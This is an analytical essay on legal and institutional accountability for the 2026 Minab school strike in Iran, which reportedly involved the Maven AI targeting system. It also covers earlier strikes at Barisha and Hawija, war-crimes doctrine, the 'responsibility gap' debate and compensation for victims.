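On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

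The missile was almost certainly American. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Shalev adds that no other country in the war fires Tomahawks. The death toll is less certain. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while the local prosecutor counted 156 and Iranian state media reported 168.

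The mission of independent experts reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the nearby base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House dismissed the body behind the mission as a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it did not consider the findings credible.

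The mission was independent of Washington but had little access to evidence. Its report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters, draws on 73 witnesses, satellite images, video and 75 documents from the Iranian government. The investigators could not enter Iran, and their chair, Sara Hossain, said the findings captured only part of what had happened (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). Shalev reports that they wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. So they could establish much about what the missile hit, but not what American staff had seen on their screens.

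Most of what the public knows about the cause of the Minab strike comes from unnamed US officials. People involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven Smart System recommended it as a target for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes.

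Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images showed the site had changed, with separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, and that some intelligence analysts recognised what these meant, but the information did not reach the main targeting database. One analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a note that nobody else saw, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The target-development platform itself contained these warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

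Officials have disagreed about how much to blame AI. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who attributed the strike to human error. It added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. The two accounts are compatible. The error probably began in a database that people maintained, and Maven passed it on to staff who had little time and perhaps trusted the result too much. If so, testing how well Maven's models recognise objects would not have revealed the problem. A slower process might have relied on the same record and led to the same strike, but it would have given someone more time to act on the warnings.

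Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in the narrow sense that the software correctly reproduced a wrong record. Even so, the screen may not have shown the record's age clearly, or staff may have been able to dismiss an alert with one click. By November, the company was emphasising civilian protection in its appeal to Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

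The Pentagon has released very little. It opened its inquiry into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members who were involved. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Yet an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. Others told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible (cited in Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*).

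Members of Congress have pressed for the findings. In June, senators sought to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report, according to *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (ABC News, 2026). Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth in October for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

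The Pentagon controls what the public learns from the inquiry into its own conduct, and when, although the Jerusalem Post calls the inquiry independent. The investigators may still have done honest work, and the officials' accounts of serious faults in their own organisation suggest that the inquiry was at least not a whitewash. But without the report, nobody outside can check whether the officials described its findings fairly, or whether the investigators looked for other outdated entries among the roughly 1,000 targets that US forces struck that day.

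### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), one of Maven's models detected the men's vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

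The US military rejected a man's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book.

Maven may have made no mistake, since it did detect a vehicle, if that is what the model was meant to detect. But detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside or whether they are a threat, and someone had to decide that during a dangerous raid. An investigator would want to know whether the screen displayed "vehicle" or something more alarming, and what other evidence the commander had that the men were hostile.

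Barakat could not have raised these questions in his claim because he did not know that software had found him. The military's reviewers may have known, but their published decision gave outsiders no reason to ask for Maven's records. Seven years later, those records may no longer exist. A force could avoid this problem by telling claimants whether AI contributed to a strike, even if it must keep the details secret. Otherwise, as with the strikes in Somalia, outsiders have little chance of learning which strikes Maven supported.

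### Hawija and the missing footage

An investigation can fail for lack of records even when no AI is involved. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside blew up, devastating the surrounding neighbourhood and killing at least 70 civilians by most estimates. The Dutch public learned that its air force was responsible only when journalists reported it in 2019.

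The government then set up an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. The commission reported in January 2025 and criticised the Dutch forces' heavy reliance on American intelligence and the ministry's incomplete reports to parliament. It could not establish exactly how many people had died.

The commission had also worked without footage that the defence ministry believed it had lost. Weeks after the report was published, the ministry announced it had found video at an air base. The ministry could not dictate the commission's conclusions, but its poor archives limited what the commission could examine. An inquiry into an AI-supported strike would depend on more records, possibly held by an ally or a supplier as well as the ministry. If an inventory of those records were deposited with an outside body soon after a strike, a commission would at least know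 which records should exist.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

Armed forces need staff who can receive allegations, look for patterns and suggest changes. In 2022 the Pentagon formally established the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme to do this. It grew to about 200 people, including roughly 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. According to *Old intelligence and AI?*, an article on Newswav that quotes ProPublica's reporting, the Pentagon has since cut most of the programme. Wes Bryant, who worked at the centre, told ProPublica that the programme exists mostly on paper. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and only a handful of positions returned during the war with Iran.

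Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. A specialist would plausibly have recognised the school. Semafor notes that a fair amount of public information about it was available, and that satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance. But a team of ten could not have examined 1,000 first-day targets closely in a few hours. It would have needed to work through the list in the months before the war, or focus on sites with old intelligence.

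Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors. He said the biggest risk was that nobody would check the AI's answer afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI features that help prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. One such feature could block a targeting tool from recommending any site whose intelligence nobody had verified in the past year. An alert that staff can ignore is a weaker safeguard, if CNN's sources are right about what happened before Minab.

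Restoring the specialist posts inside the Pentagon would help outside investigators, because the specialists' offices collect many of the records and allegations that investigators need. It would not create independent oversight, because the specialists' review is internal.

### States, commanders, operators and developers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not software advised them. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, a state that violates the laws of war may have to pay compensation. A claimant has to show that the state broke a rule, but not that an official meant to kill civilians. If staff did everything feasible to verify a target and were still wrong, many lawyers would say there was no violation. In Minab, much would depend on whether staff could feasibly have rechecked an old record. A lack of time would be a weak excuse,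 because the United States chose when to start its campaign and the changes to the site had been visible for years.

Commanders can be guilty of a war crime if they knowingly order an unlawful attack. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine is hard to apply to a software error because software cannot commit a crime. If the operator also committed no crime, because they honestly believed the target was a military building, the commander is not liable under the doctrine.

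The operator is usually the easiest person to identify. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they had little control over. Operators can still be at fault, for example if they ignore an alert that intelligence is six years old, but investigators should also ask how many alerts appeared that day and whether anyone had time to follow them up.

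A developer is further from the attack and may never learn that it took place. To convict a developer of helping to commit a war crime, a prosecutor would generally have to prove at least that the developer knew the tool would contribute to the crime. Hiding a known fault might be fraud against the customer without being a war crime.

Civil claims against developers face other obstacles. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It reasoned that neither the government nor its suppliers had a legal duty to take reasonable care towards people against whom the military directs force in combat. The court applied this rule even though the passengers were civilians whom the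 crew had mistaken for attackers, so families in Minab would probably face the same barrier if they sued Palantir in the United States.

### Why intent is hard to prove

Most serious war crimes require intent or knowledge. An officer who orders a missile strike on a school, believing it is a naval facility, intends to hit the building but does not intend to attack a school. The UN mission's finding that the school was the intended point of impact therefore does not by itself prove that anyone meant to kill children.

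After the 2009 tanker strike, German prosecutors closed the case against the colonel because he had believed that only insurgents were near the tankers. He had relied on an informant, but an officer who relied on a faulty AI recommendation could raise the same defence.

AI adds a difficulty because users may know a tool's error rate without knowing which outputs are wrong. Suppose a tool is right about 90% of the people it nominates, and a commander authorises attacks on 100 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one person is a civilian is:

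1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997%

The commander can be almost certain that the list includes a civilian, but the operator who approves any one name sees only a 10% chance that the person is a civilian. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person must generally be aware that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events to be criminally responsible for it. A prosecutor could argue that the commander meets this test for the list as a whole, but criminal courts usually examine particular attacks, and it is uncertain whether they would accept the argument.

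Some courts have set a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, roughly the acceptance of a known and unjustified risk, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, ignoring repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence could be important evidence. National military law may also punish negligence as a breach of duty. After US aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges because it judged the attack unintentional.

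Lowering the standard for war crimes would make convictions easier, but it could also punish soldiers for reasonable mistakes, because they often have to decide with poor information. Military offences based on neglect of duty are better suited to most of these failures, provided they also apply to the people who approve the tool and decide how staff will use it.

### The claim of a responsibility gap

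In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine causes harm and nobody could have predicted or controlled its behaviour. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He said it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who cannot foresee what the weapon will learn, or the commander, who does not choose the particular target, and that punishing the machine would be pointless. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

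The argument is weaker for decision-support systems because a person approves each attack. But a related problem arises when many people each make a small mistake. At Minab, according to the officials' accounts, nobody updated the main database, and some people ignored warnings or trusted Maven too much. Each could point to someone else who should have caught the error. A court that heard all the evidence might still find no individual guilty of a serious crime.

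West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that existing law is sufficient to maintain accountability because states remain responsible for their armed forces, and commanders for their decisions and their subordinates. She considers it more useful to define what commanders need before they can rely on an AI system for which they will be liable, and names predictability, training and discipline. West interprets "appropriate care", the phrase in the US-led political declaration on military AI, as requiring commanders and operators to make conscious decisions for each context, based on the system's function, their training, their knowledge of the target and the requirements of humanitarian law.

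The declaration's standard of appropriate care is a good answer to the claim that nobody can be legally responsible. A commander who used a tool without knowing how it performed would have failed to meet that standard, and could not blame the machine for the failure. But breaching the standard is not automatically a crime. Command responsibility also still has the problem that it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime.

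State responsibility covers more of the remaining cases, but a claim needs a court or other body that can hear it. The United States withdrew from the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another state can sue it there only with its consent or under a treaty that allows the suit. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, and the United States could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. Gulf News notes that the UN mission's findings are not binding but could support future cases.

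The larger gap is therefore in evidence and enforcement, and it existed before AI. The 2015 hospital strike involved no known AI recommendation, yet it led to no criminal charges. AI can widen the gap by spreading a decision across more people and hiding part of it in software. Even without a prosecution, a published investigation would narrow the gap by showing who was responsible for each failure.

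The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Extending this to AI-supported targeting would give states a financial reason to find and fix faults. It could also give them a reason to hide which strikes involved AI, so the same rule would need to apply to every strike.

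### Compensation

Victims can rarely enforce compensation themselves. Governments more often make voluntary payments without admitting fault, and the amounts vary widely. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the Vincennes shot down their airliner, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The settlement ended a case that Iran brought at the International Court of Justice, partly under a 1955 treaty between the two countries. That treaty ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew, which removed one way to bring a similar case over Minab.

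Victims whose governments have less leverage have received much less. After the 2015 hospital strike, the US military offered about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. The Netherlands initially committed about €4.4 million to projects such as restoring electricity in Hawija, but did not offer individual compensation.

Payments of this kind usually depend on the military's own finding that it harmed civilians. Because the military rejected Barakat's claim, it did not count the loss of his arm as civilian harm. An independent body that had access to the log and could review such rejections would help people in his position more than a larger fund would.

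A government can pay before it finishes investigating its software. For Minab, the Pentagon would only have to accept that its missile hit the school, which its own inquiry had indicated by May. Payments for the 157 people whom the UN mission counted would total about $23.6 million at the lower Vincennes rate, unadjusted for inflation, or $942,000 at the hospital rate. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments to civilians, which would cover only the smaller sum.
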